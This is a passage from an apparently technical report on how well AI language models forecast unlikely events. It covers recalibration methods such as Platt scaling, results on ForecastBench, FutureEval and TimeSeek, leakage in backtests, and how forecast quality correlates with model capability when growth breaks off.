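The model's reasons for going higher were that swimmers break records disproportionately often at major meets and that the pool for the Paris Olympics was about to open. It also allowed for a problem with the Wikipedia page, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns".

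The Olympic argument could justify o3's answer of 3%. A rate of 0.13% a week is about 6.8% a year. Suppose there is roughly one Olympics or world championships a year, and two-fifths of the risk to the record falls at those meets. The chance of losing the record in a month that includes one is then about 2.7% from the meet and 0.3% from everything else, or 3% in total.

However, nothing in the printed extract suggests that o3 made such a calculation or explains where the 98% came from, and the model described its last adjustment as a hedge. Murphy reports that swimmers kept their records in about 99% of cases across ForecastBench, which suggests a typical risk of around 1%, though most of those cases presumably did not involve an Olympics. The outcome is weak evidence for either estimate, because a record is only 1.02 times as likely to survive if the risk is 0.6% as it is if the risk is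 3%.

The other extract is a less persuasive example of hedging, because the forecast was only about one point below the base rate. The question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. The model found that the index had risen in about 61% of past months and forecast 60%, and the index rose. Better evidence of hedging would be that forecasts become more accurate when they are moved further from 50%, which Alur and colleagues also tested.

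### Platt scaling

Platt scaling works on the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. It multiplies them by a constant a and can add a shift b:

new log odds = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

Without a shift, this is the same as raising the odds to the power a:

p′/(1 − p′) = (p/(1 − p))^a

If a is greater than 1, every forecast except 50% becomes more extreme. Forecasters have long used a similar method called extremizing, which averages the log odds of several forecasts and multiplies the result by a constant. Averaging log odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, so extremizing is Platt scaling applied to that mean, as Alur and colleagues show. Their own system instead applies Platt scaling to a single combined forecast, which lets it keep the supervisor agent's corrections.

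Making an average forecast more extreme makes sense when the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people start from a base rate of 10%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that lowers their estimate to 1%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should estimate about 0.09%, but the average of the two estimates is still 1%. This argument is weaker for ten runs of one model, because the runs may well use the same articles.

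Alur and colleagues used √3, or about 1.73, as their constant, following a proposal by Neyman and Roughgarden. On the ForecastBench questions from July 2024, this reduced the system's average Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The superforecasters' median scored 0.1110 on the same questions, so the correction moved the system from slightly behind them to slightly ahead, although the final difference was not statistically significant. A constant of 1.72 would have improved the superforecasters' own scores the most, so if the correction removes hedging, the superforecasters were hedging too.

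Most of the gain came from forecasts in the middle of the range. The improvement was largest for forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. Applied to smaller probabilities, the same formula has much larger proportional effects:

| Stated probability | After scaling by √3 | Reduced by a factor of | After scaling by 2.27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 19% | 1.6 | 13% |
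| 10% | 2.2% | 4.6 | 0.68% |
| 3% | 0.24% | 12 | 0.037% |
| 1% | 0.035% | 29 | 0.0030% |
| 0.1% | 0.00064% | 157 | 0.000016% |

Recalibration lowers the model's 3% forecast that Cielo would lose his record to 0.24%, less than half the 0.6% base rate the model had calculated. Only a 5% forecast would have become 0.6%. If the true chance was 0.6%, the correction still improved the forecast, because 0.24% is closer than 3%. If the Olympics raised the chance to 3%, the corrected forecast is too low by a factor of 12.

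The correction would change both of the bond lender's decisions. It lowers a stated 5% chance of default, at which the lender should sell, to 0.6%, at which the lender should hold the bonds uninsured. With the correction, the lender would not buy insurance until the model's stated probability reached about 6%, and would not sell until it reached about 13%. If the original 5% was right, holding the bonds uninsured would cost the lender an average of $1.25 million more than selling.

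Scaling also widens the gap between averaging methods. For the three runs at 0.1%, 0.1% and 5%, the arithmetic mean was about 4.6 times the geometric mean of the odds. After multiplying the log odds by √3, the two results are 0.092% and 0.0063%, a ratio of about 15.

### Why the middle says little about the tail

The last column of the table uses 2.27, the constant that would have given Alur and colleagues' system its best score on the benchmark. They chose not to use it, to avoid tailoring the system to those questions, and describe the extra improvement as modest. Yet this constant turns a stated 1% into 0.0030%, less than a tenth of the 0.035% that √3 gives. The benchmark score differs so little between the two constants that we can't use it to determine which is right for rare events.

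The Brier score is largely responsible. Suppose that scaling by √3 is right for forecasts of 30% but that forecasts of 1% were already correct. Scaling then improves the Brier score of each 30% forecast by 0.0127 on average and worsens that of each 1% forecast by 0.000093. The gain on one 30% forecast would offset the loss on about 136 forecasts of 1%. Under the log score, it would offset the loss on only one or two. Anyone who chooses or defends a constant by its Brier score is therefore relying almost entirely on forecasts in the middle of the range.

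The formula assumes, with little justification, that one constant fits every forecast. A model might output 30% instead of 19% because it hedges, but output 1% because it retrieved a base rate of 1%. The 1% needs no correction. Platt scaling without a shift treats any distance from 50% as understated evidence, even when the distance comes entirely from the base rate.

About 300 independent events would be enough to catch a large error of this kind, as in the earlier test of 0.1% against 1%. If the model's 1% forecasts are right, about three of the events should happen. If the corrected value of 0.035% is right, there is about a 90% chance that none will.

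### When recalibration makes forecasts worse

Scaling by √3 does not always help, even in the middle of the range. Yuan and colleagues, whose paper shares an author and a laboratory with the earlier study, tried the same constant on GPT-5.1 with web search. On 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, Platt scaling worsened the average Brier score by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

The difference may be due to averaging. Alur and colleagues scaled the mean of ten runs, while Yuan and colleagues scaled single runs. Random error makes a forecaster's lowest numbers too low, as the earlier example of 500 events with a 1% chance showed, and scaling lowers them further. Averaging first removes some of that error. In Yuan and colleagues' test, averaging ten runs without scaling reduced the score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. The prompt may also have mattered, since it included a statement that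 GPT-5.1's score would penalize overconfidence. Testing the scaling constant on the ten-run average would help separate these explanations.

In the same test, reducing every forecast by the same proportion improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.1498. This lowers high forecasts as well as low ones, whereas Platt scaling raises the high ones. The result suggests that the model gave somewhat too much probability to "yes" overall and that hedging toward 50% was not the main problem, though the improvement was small.

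Contrary to Alur and colleagues, Dai and colleagues found that models' stated forecasts were overconfident, meaning too far from 50%, and they cite several earlier studies that found the same. These forecasts mostly came from single answers, so random error could again explain part of the disagreement. Either way, a user can't assume that a new model hedges and needs its forecasts pushed further from 50%.

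The name "Platt scaling" can itself mislead. Dai and colleagues' version multiplies the stated probability, not its log odds:

new log odds = A × p + B

One form of Platt scaling replaces a stated probability p with 1/(1 + e^−(Ap + B)), where A and B are learned from earlier questions. When A is positive, this formula has a floor, because p can't be less than zero. With A = 5 and B = −3, values invented for illustration, stated probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 3% become 4.8%, 5.0% and 5.5%. The version that Alur and colleagues use would spread the same three forecasts much further apart in relative terms. A paper that reports only that it "applied Platt scaling" could therefore have raised its smallest probabilities or cut them by a factor of 100.

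A correction learned on one set of questions may also fail on another. Dai and colleagues' version, fitted to data from Metaculus and Polymarket, improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, from 0.158 to 0.142 on questions from those platforms. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, it worsened the score from 0.238 to 0.251.

Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, also did worse than no correction on the Kalshi questions. It groups past forecasts of similar size and replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its group, choosing the groups so that this frequency never falls as the forecasts rise. This is risky near zero. If none of the events with the 200 lowest forecasts in the training data happened, the method changes any new forecast in that range to 0%. By the rule of three, the true rate for such forecasts could be as high as 1.5%.

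### Corrections that depend on the question

The shift b in Platt scaling can address the problem of base rates by moving the forecast that the formula leaves unchanged, which is 50% when b is zero. The shift needed depends on the base rate of the class of events. With a constant of √3, a shift of about 3.4 would suit a class with a base rate of 1%, because it would leave forecasts of 1% unchanged.

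Murphy tested a correction of this kind, with one constant for all of ForecastBench but a separate shift for each of its nine sources. The shifts were separate because the model tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on temperature questions from a database called DBnomics. A penalty kept the shifts small. Without it, if none of the events in a source's questions had happened, that source's shift could go toward minus infinity, pushing every forecast on its questions toward zero.

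In preliminary tests on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, adding the separate shifts improved scores slightly more than ordinary Platt scaling did. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no statistically clear gain overall. These results may still overstate the benefit, because the data used to fit the correction could include the same question it was tested on, with a different deadline.

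One shift per source is also too coarse for rare events. ForecastBench's questions from Wikipedia include whether a vaccine for some disease will exist by a certain date, which almost never happens within a few months, and whether a swimmer will still hold a record, which almost always happens. A negative shift lowers the forecast probability of a vaccine but raises the forecast probability that the swimmer loses the record. A separate shift for each type of question would avoid this, but each would have to be estimated from fewer past cases.

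The forecast for Cielo's record shows how much recalibration depends on the reference point. Scaling by √3 away from 50% turns the model's 3% chance that he would lose the record into 0.24%. Scaling by the same constant away from the base rate of 0.6% turns it into about 9%, because the formula then assumes that the model raised its estimate from 0.6% to 3% in response to evidence about the Olympics, but didn't raise it enough. Neither formula can determine whether the model raised its estimate because of evidence or out of caution.

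Dai and colleagues' own method, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, uses the content of the question. A small language model takes the question and another model's forecast as input and produces a distribution over the event's possible probabilities. This distribution combines five beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its average becomes the new forecast, and its spread measures the uncertainty in that estimate. The calibrator can therefore correct two forecasts of 3% differently if one is about a swimming record and the other about a coup.

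The researchers trained the calibrator on the outcomes of 7,824 questions and on human forecasts of the same events. For Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, it reduced the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, compared with 0.129 for their version of Platt scaling. It also outperformed Platt scaling on the Kalshi questions, where it reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 0.238 to 0.228.

These are averages over all questions, and parts of the design make the calibrator less suited to very small probabilities. The human forecasts from Metaculus came as histograms with 100 bins, each one percentage point wide, so they don't distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.9% chance. The researchers also restricted the shape of the beta distributions to prevent overly extreme forecasts. They trained the calibrator on outcomes with the log score, which is sensitive to rare events, but then selected the best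 versions by Brier score.

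## Model results on yes-or-no questions with unlikely outcomes

On yes-or-no questions, the best systems now score about as well as elite human forecasters, but those scores depend mostly on forecasts well above 5%. Models do less well on tests that separate questions by how likely the event seemed, and these tests are too small to show how accurate a 1% forecast is.

### Where the best systems stand

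In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. Tests of equal accuracy gave p-values from 0.14 to 0.41. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. It generates sub-questions, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to produce a final forecast from their reasoning. Parity came slightly earlier than the late 2026 date that Bastani and colleagues had projected at a time when GPT-4.5 led the models, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081.

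Metaculus's contests, now called FutureEval, are a cleaner comparison in one respect, because the organizers hide the human forecasts from the bots. A team of ten top bots competes with ten Pro Forecasters. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. In *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the bots average −1.25 over 99 questions in the spring of 2026, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. This means that they typically gave the actual outcome about 1.2% less probability than the Pros did, in relative terms. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20.03, or about 18% less.

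The gap was smaller still in the summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 and a p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could have been somewhat better. Four of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, blogger Scott Alexander (2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that we still need to learn how quickly their performance declines on other kinds of questions. About a year earlier, the institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. This matters because forecasters often estimate the probability of a rare event by multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities.

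### The dispute over parity

The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also notes that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and it considers the results more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than outperforming them. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published the results by early December.

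Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects more strongly. The superforecasters worked largely alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment also denies that the market questions are mostly about novel events. Sports and climate databases help with two of the institute's examples, whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these objections seem fair.

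Its third objection is that systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters each market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts followed those prices almost exactly. The July announcement did not discuss this problem.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions to measure how well a forecaster would score by copying the displayed market price. ForecastBench publishes scores as an index equal to 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for difficulty. Copying the price would score 70.9. The benchmark's own baseline models had a median score of 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Most of their apparent skill therefore came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it.

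Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. This comparison is a little harsh because it uses the market price on the due date, ten days newer than the price forecasters saw. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying the price they were shown.

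Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the newer price, by 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points. Both results are significant if we test only those two, which is reasonable because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis. Cassi's system could not have scored this well by only copying the displayed price, so it probably added information. The superforecasters also had the displayed prices, and some mentioned them in their written explanations.

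Good Judgment argues that human forecasters can still identify where markets are wrong. It cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. In September 2025 the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut came. But one cut, which both forecasts already considered likely, doesn't show that the chance of no cut was closer to zero than to 8%. Under the log score, a forecast of 100% scored 0.08 nats better than one of 92%, but it would have received an infinite penalty if the central bank had left rates alone.

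### Why the averages reveal little below 5%

Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. The Brier score is barely affected by errors in such small probabilities. Suppose a system forecast 5% for every unlikely outcome in that half, when the true probability was 1%. Its average score over all market questions would worsen by 0.0008. Forecasting 0.1% instead would worsen it by only 0.00004. Both changes would be too small to detect, since the 95% interval for Cassi's lead over the market runs from 0.0055 to 0.0403.

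There is even less data on the superforecasters. Only 57 of their market questions have resolved, yet these count for half of their overall score, the same as their 521 dataset questions. If about 28 of the 57 had near-certain prices, and the expected outcome had occurred every time, the true rate of surprises could still be as high as 10%. Probably fewer than 28 had near-certain prices, because the superforecasters' questions came disproportionately from the middle of the price range.

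Price copying is also hard to detect when market prices are near zero. Following the institute, Dominus counts a forecast as a copy if it is within half a percentage point of the market price. By that rule, 67% of one anonymous entry's forecasts were copies. But if the market price is 0.3%, any forecast from 0 to 0.8% counts as a copy. A model that independently answered 1% to every very unlikely question would appear to copy prices between 0.5% and 1.5%. Dominus acknowledges that a forecast's similarity to the price does not show how the system produced it.

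FutureEval uses a logarithmic score, which is more sensitive to small probabilities. If the Pros give an event a 1% chance and the bots give it 3%, the bots lose 2 points if it doesn't happen and gain 110 if it does. If one such event had happened among the 99 spring questions, it would have raised the bots' average by 1.1 points, almost enough to erase the Pros' lead. The spring results may show a similar effect. The Pros scored higher on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. We would expect that pattern if the Pros were more confident and usually right, though other differences could also produce it.

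Two thirds of the spring contest's yes-or-no questions resolved "no", similar to the roughly 70% on Metaculus's main site. So most of the contest's "no" answers came from questions about events that were not rare. A forecaster who knew only this rate would give every question a 33% chance of "yes", and the contest mainly rewards distinguishing events with a 10% chance from those with a 60% chance.

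In Metaculus's 2024 contests, bots made far fewer forecasts below 20% than the Pros did. When the true probability is 5%, a bot that forecasts 20% scores an average of 9.4 points per question worse than a Pro who forecasts 5%. That is large compared with the 11.3 points by which bots trailed the Pros in the third quarter of 2024. The gap was much smaller in 2026, which suggests that bots have mostly overcome this problem, but we can't tell from it whether they can distinguish 2% from 0.2%.

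The design of some bots makes that distinction difficult. Metaculus prompts its in-house bots to give a final probability between 0 and 100 in the form "ZZ%", which seems to encourage whole numbers, and tells them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. According to Metaculus's *FutureEval*, most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result, and cap it at a minimum and maximum. A contest win by a capped bot therefore doesn't show how well it estimates probabilities below its minimum.

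A single surprise is weak evidence about how accurate small probabilities are in general. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did solve one. Alexander chose this case as an example of a failure, so it is better evidence when combined with similar cases. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament on existential risk also gave low probabilities to AI achievements that then happened, which suggests a shared error about AI progress more than a general tendency to underestimate probabilities.

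### Forecasts against near-certain markets

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) is a more direct test because it separates questions by market price. It used 150 yes-or-no markets from Kalshi, 73% of which resolved "no". Ten models made forecasts at five points in each market's life, from just after it opened to just before it closed, without seeing the price. They made forecasts both with and without web search, and search results were limited to pages from before the forecast date.

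The researchers report a skill score, equal to 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by the market's. A positive number means the model was more accurate than the market, and −1 means its Brier score was twice as high. With web search, the results were as follows:

| Market price | Forecasts per model | Skill of Claude Opus 4.5 | Models that beat the market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% to 60% | 129 | +0.30 | 7 of 10 |
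| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | 100 | +0.07 | 2 of 10 |
| 10% to 30%, or 70% to 90% | 267 | −0.19 | 0 of 10 |
| Below 10%, or above 90% | 254 | −0.69 | 0 of 10 |

The other nine models did worse than Claude on the near-certain markets, scoring from −0.83 to −1.68. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the pattern is consistent across models.

Models' poor skill scores on near-certain markets come partly from how the score is calculated. If a market correctly prices an event at 1%, its expected Brier score is 0.0099. A model that estimates 10% has an expected score of 0.018, which gives it a skill of −0.82. If the market correctly prices the event at 50% and the model makes the same nine-point error, its skill is only −0.03. The same error can therefore lower the skill score about 25 times as much on a near-certain market.

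That isn't the whole explanation, because Dominus found a similar pattern on ForecastBench using plain differences between Brier scores. The average entry did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, and its relative score was 0.035 worse on near-certain questions. Among the 90 strongest entries, the difference was only 0.013. Better forecasters apparently have the same problem to a lesser degree.

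Claude's skill also varied with timing, falling from +0.17 just after markets opened to −0.83 just before they closed. The typical market lasted 89 days, so the last forecast came within about a day of the close, when traders may already have known most of the answer. Many near-certain prices presumably come from this stage. A model that fails to match them may have missed the latest news rather than misjudged how often rare events happen. Comparing near-certain prices early and late in a market's life would help separate these two errors.

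Search raised every model's skill at the last checkpoint, by between 0.73 and 1.71. But it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and checkpoint, and it lowered the skill of seven of the ten models on political markets. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics without search, with a skill of −0.005, but fell to −0.48 with search. Search results may make an unlikely political event seem more likely than it is, because journalists write much more about coups and resignations that might happen than about those that won't. Lee and colleagues do not test this explanation.

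### When Claude disagreed with the market

Lee and colleagues found that 303 of Claude's 750 forecasts differed from the market price by more than 20 percentage points. Among these, Claude was more accurate than the market 81% of the time when the price was between 40% and 60%, but only 19.8% of the time (16 of 81 cases) when the price was below 10% or above 90%.

Claude lost four times out of five, which is still better than the market prices implied. If the price is below 10%, a forecast that differs by more than 20 points must be higher, so Claude wins if the event happens and loses if it doesn't. The reverse holds for prices above 90%. Claude's 16 wins are therefore the cases in which an outcome with an implied chance of less than 10% came true. If the prices were right, we would expect about eight wins at most.

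Claude's disagreement may thus have been a real sign that the market was too confident, but Claude went much too far. Its Brier score in these 81 cases was 1.72 times the market's. Suppose for simplicity that the market gave every unlikely outcome a 5% chance. Claude's score is then equivalent to giving each one a 59% chance, when about 20% of them happened. A forecast of 20% would have scored 0.159, better than the market's 0.181. An average that gave the market three times as much weight as Claude would have been close to that forecast, at 18.5%.

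This result is only suggestive. Each market appears at up to five checkpoints, so the 81 cases could come from as few as 17 markets and the 16 wins from as few as four. The group also combines unlikely events with likely events that failed to happen. Still, when a capable model gives 40% to something that the market puts at 4%, a user should probably read the model's reasons and check whether it has found or missed something, rather than simply adopt or dismiss its number.

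### Forecasts without search

Li and colleagues gave models only the text of each Polymarket question. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 on, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. The researchers compared these with a reference score of 0.216, obtained by using the overall share of questions that resolved "yes" as the probability for every question. That score implies a share of about 32% or 68%, presumably 32% given the proportions on other platforms.

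The models therefore improved on a constant forecast by only 0.024 to 0.033. The larger of two Alibaba Qwen models was indistinguishable from the constant forecast, and the smaller was worse. Newer or more expensive Claude models were not significantly better than older or cheaper ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 was significantly worse than Opus 4.1. The constant forecast uses a base rate calculated from the outcomes, which no real forecaster would have, but this advantage is slight on a sample this large.

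For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the improvement over the constant forecast equals the variance of the forecasts. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 were perfectly calibrated, its improvement of 0.030 would imply a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points around an average near 32%. Forecasts split evenly between 14% and 49% would fit this, and so would a set with 23% of forecasts at zero and the rest at 41%. Both sets would get the same average score, although only the second includes small probabilities.

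A category's score may be low only because most of its events didn't happen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports, but if only 15% of the weather questions had resolved "yes", answering 15% to all of them would have scored 0.128.

Li and colleagues also found that the models' errors were much more alike on later questions. The average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.42 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.62 on those that resolved from mid-2025 on. This similarity limits how much averaging the models can improve their forecasts. In *TimeSeek*, by contrast, the correlations between models' and markets' absolute errors were only 0.19 to 0.41. This is another reason to combine a model's forecast with a market price where one exists.

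Results on KalshiBench are less encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions that resolved after the models' training cutoffs. All five were overconfident, and most scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227. The paper compares this with a typical 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters on similar questions, but such scores depend heavily on the questions, and superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench.

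KalshiBench has 300 questions, so it can reveal gross overconfidence but not much about how well models estimate the probabilities of unlikely events. If a model gave 30 events probabilities below 5% and three of them happened, the observed rate would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 27%.

### How models can be both hedged and overconfident

Li and colleagues write that the Claude models converge on the same "hedged" predictions, whereas KalshiBench found overconfidence. Two studies of recalibration, one by Alur and colleagues and one by Dai and colleagues, disagree in the same way. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies gave models different information and measured different things.

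A model without search should give less extreme forecasts than a well-informed trader. Suppose a government is about to sign a treaty and the news has reported that the ceremony is tomorrow. The trader may be right to forecast 98%. A model given only the question may be right to forecast 40%, if treaties at that stage of negotiation are signed by the deadline 40% of the time. The model's forecast looks hedged next to the market price but could be perfectly calibrated. Pushing it toward 0% or 100% with Platt scaling would make it worse, because scaling doesn't supply the missing news.

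Grouping the questions differently can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same forecasts, as it can with human forecasters. *TimeSeek* groups questions by market price, which makes a model's random errors near 0% or 100% look like hedging. The same errors look like overconfidence on a calibration curve, which groups questions by the model's own forecast.

Some studies ask for a model's confidence in its chosen answer instead of the probability of the event. A model can be overconfident in its chosen answers overall and still give unlikely events probabilities that are too high. Suppose a model answers "no" to 300 questions with 90% confidence and is right on 282, or 94%. It answers "yes" to another 100 with the same confidence and is right on 60. It is overconfident overall because it is right only 85.5% of the time. But its "no" answers implied a 10% chance of each event, and only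 6% of those events happened. Lowering its confidence in all its answers to correct the overconfidence would raise that 10% further.

This could easily happen, because most benchmark questions resolve "no" and a model with a slight bias toward "yes" would make most of its confident mistakes by predicting "yes". Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by recording the probability the model assigns to the event and publishing separate results for forecasts near 0% and near 100%.

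A single overall judgment of a model's calibration can hide differences between probability ranges. A model could be overconfident in its 80% forecasts, underconfident in its 15% forecasts, and either too high or too low in its 1% forecasts. The results above don't establish which way current models err at 1%, and the direction may well differ between a question about a swimming record and one about a coup.

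### Leakage and other faults in the tests

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that many claims about AI forecasting rest on flawed tests. It divides the flaws into leakage, where the model gets information from after the forecast date, and benchmark results that do not carry over to real forecasting. Both can badly distort results for rare events.

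Most leakage occurs in backtests, where researchers ask a model about past events and try to withhold the outcomes, which its training data may contain. Li and colleagues treat questions as unseen if they resolved on or after 30 June 2025, but they list later training cutoffs for three of the four Claude models, including one of January 2026, so those models' training data could include some of the outcomes. This seems not to have helped much, since Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score and was the only one of the four with an earlier cutoff.

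Search can also reveal the outcome to a model. Researchers can limit results to pages from before the forecast date, as Lee and colleagues did, but publishers edit old pages without changing the date. A search engine may also rank an old article highly only because of what happened later, as when a minor warning about a bank attracts few links until the bank fails.

Leaks of this kind distort scores most when a rare event occurs, because that is when knowing the answer improves the score most. Take 300 events with a 1% chance each, three of which happen. A forecaster who correctly says 1% every time has an average log penalty of 0.056 nats. If a model gives the same forecasts, except that a leaked article reveals one of the three events and the model gives it 90%, its average penalty is 0.041. The leak on that one question reduces the penalty by more than a quarter and makes the model appear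 to have foreseen the event.

The absence of news can also leak information about the outcome. A coup generates thousands of articles, so a model trained on news from the relevant month that mentions no coup can safely answer "no". Its very low forecasts would then look justified in the backtest, but it will have no such record when it forecasts future events.

Testing only on questions that have resolved introduces a subtler error. For example, if 1,000 questions each ask whether a rare event will happen within ten years, and each event has a 1% chance of happening in each year, the right forecast for each question is about 9.6%. After one year, about ten questions have resolved "yes" and the other 990 are still open. A test on the resolved questions would include only "yes" outcomes, so the correct forecast would look much too low, and a model that always answers "yes" to questions with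 distant deadlines would get a perfect score. Researchers can prevent this by including only questions whose deadlines have passed, whether or not they resolved early.

ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid most leakage because their questions are about events that have not happened yet. But in a season when no rare event happens, a live contest favors bots whose small probabilities are too low. If a contest includes 30 independent events with a 3% chance each, the chance that none happens is about 40%. With hundreds of bots and prizes for the top few, some of the winners may have won because they underestimated risks that did not materialize. Over 300 such events, the chance that none happens is about 0.01%, so combining the results of several seasons would help identify these bots.

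## Model forecasts of whole distributions when growth breaks off

Unlike an answer to a yes-or-no question, a forecast of a whole distribution shows how extreme an outcome could be, according to the model. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), released in May, found that more capable models made worse forecasts of this kind for quantities that grow quickly and may suddenly stop growing. In November, the same research group tested newer models on different questions, and the more capable ones did better.

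### How the study measured capability and accuracy

The researchers tested 29 models, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For each question, a model gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast. The researchers joined these into a full distribution and scored it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

They then compared the models' ranking by average score with their ranking on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 would mean that they always forecast worse. Most of the correlations cover between 26 and 30 models, so their margins of error are wide.

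### Games and artificial epidemics

The first test used a benchmark described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026). It is based on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. Computer players start a game, and the software pauses it at turn 60 and writes a report a few hundred lines long. The model reads the report and forecasts quantities such as a civilization's treasury or number of cities at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. The game then continues and produces the answers, which no model can have seen in training.

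More capable models tended to forecast better at turn 90 but worse at turn 270. The correlation between capability and forecast quality fell from +0.67 to −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). The reversal was strongest for treasuries (−0.46), which fell more than 40% from their peak in 91% of cases. The correlations for territory, population and number of cities ranged from −0.36 to −0.10. The correlation was +0.22 for the number of technologies, which can't fall.

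Only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own. When Merrill and colleagues left treasuries out and pooled the other three quantities that often fall, the correlation was −0.26, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The intervals also reflect only the choice of models. The benchmark's 2,310 distributional questions come from 11 games, and other games might give a different result.

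To separate the effect of rapid growth from that of a crash, the researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics. They gave models 60 days of infections as unlabeled numbers and asked for forecasts up to 210 days ahead. Between day 70 and day 149, a public-health intervention cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The correlation was −0.62. In a control test, the numbers rose in a straight line before a similar drop. The correlation was then +0.61, or +0.70 when the drop was permanent, so a crash alone doesn't produce the reversal.

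Compounding explains much of the difference. A quantity that grows by 10% a day becomes about 490 million times larger in 210 days. If the growth then stops, a model that extends the exponential growth will be wrong by an enormous amount, while one that extends a straight line will be much closer. Some weaker models may therefore have scored better because they missed the exponential pattern, not because they expected the growth to end.

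### Real-world data

The researchers repeated the test on real data, again without telling the models what the numbers were:

| Data | Forecast horizon | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, from December 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
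| Measles cases in 1,339 US state-seasons | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles cases, same seasons | 16 weeks | −0.42 |
| Measles cases, same seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| Influenza in 10 US regions over 5 recent seasons | All horizons combined | +0.14 (not significant) |

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the growth had ended, so those results can't show how often models would fail in ordinary use. Scoring only the disasters is misleading for the same reason.

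The measles data are a better test. They cover every state and season from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, that had enough records and a peak of at least 50 weekly cases. But *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a November paper on an expanded version of the benchmark, acknowledges that the researchers used data from the complete season to place the start of each forecast before the peak. A real forecaster wouldn't know that the peak was still to come.

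Influenza showed no reversal. On older and more explosive influenza epidemics, from 1919 to 1951, the correlation was +0.22, though only seven models completed that test. Merrill and colleagues suggest that there was no reversal because influenza doesn't overshoot enough, since even these epidemics had a median overshoot of only about threefold. This is plausible, but with so few models, the true correlation could be modestly positive or negative.

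The reversal in the Freeciv games and the measles data doesn't depend on one company's models, because the correlation stayed negative whichever company's models the researchers left out. Among ten OpenAI models, the correlation was −0.80 on the game quantities that often fall. The measles result is less secure. Without three Mistral models, which were less capable but forecast well, the 16-week correlation weakened from −0.40 to −0.20 and was no longer significant.

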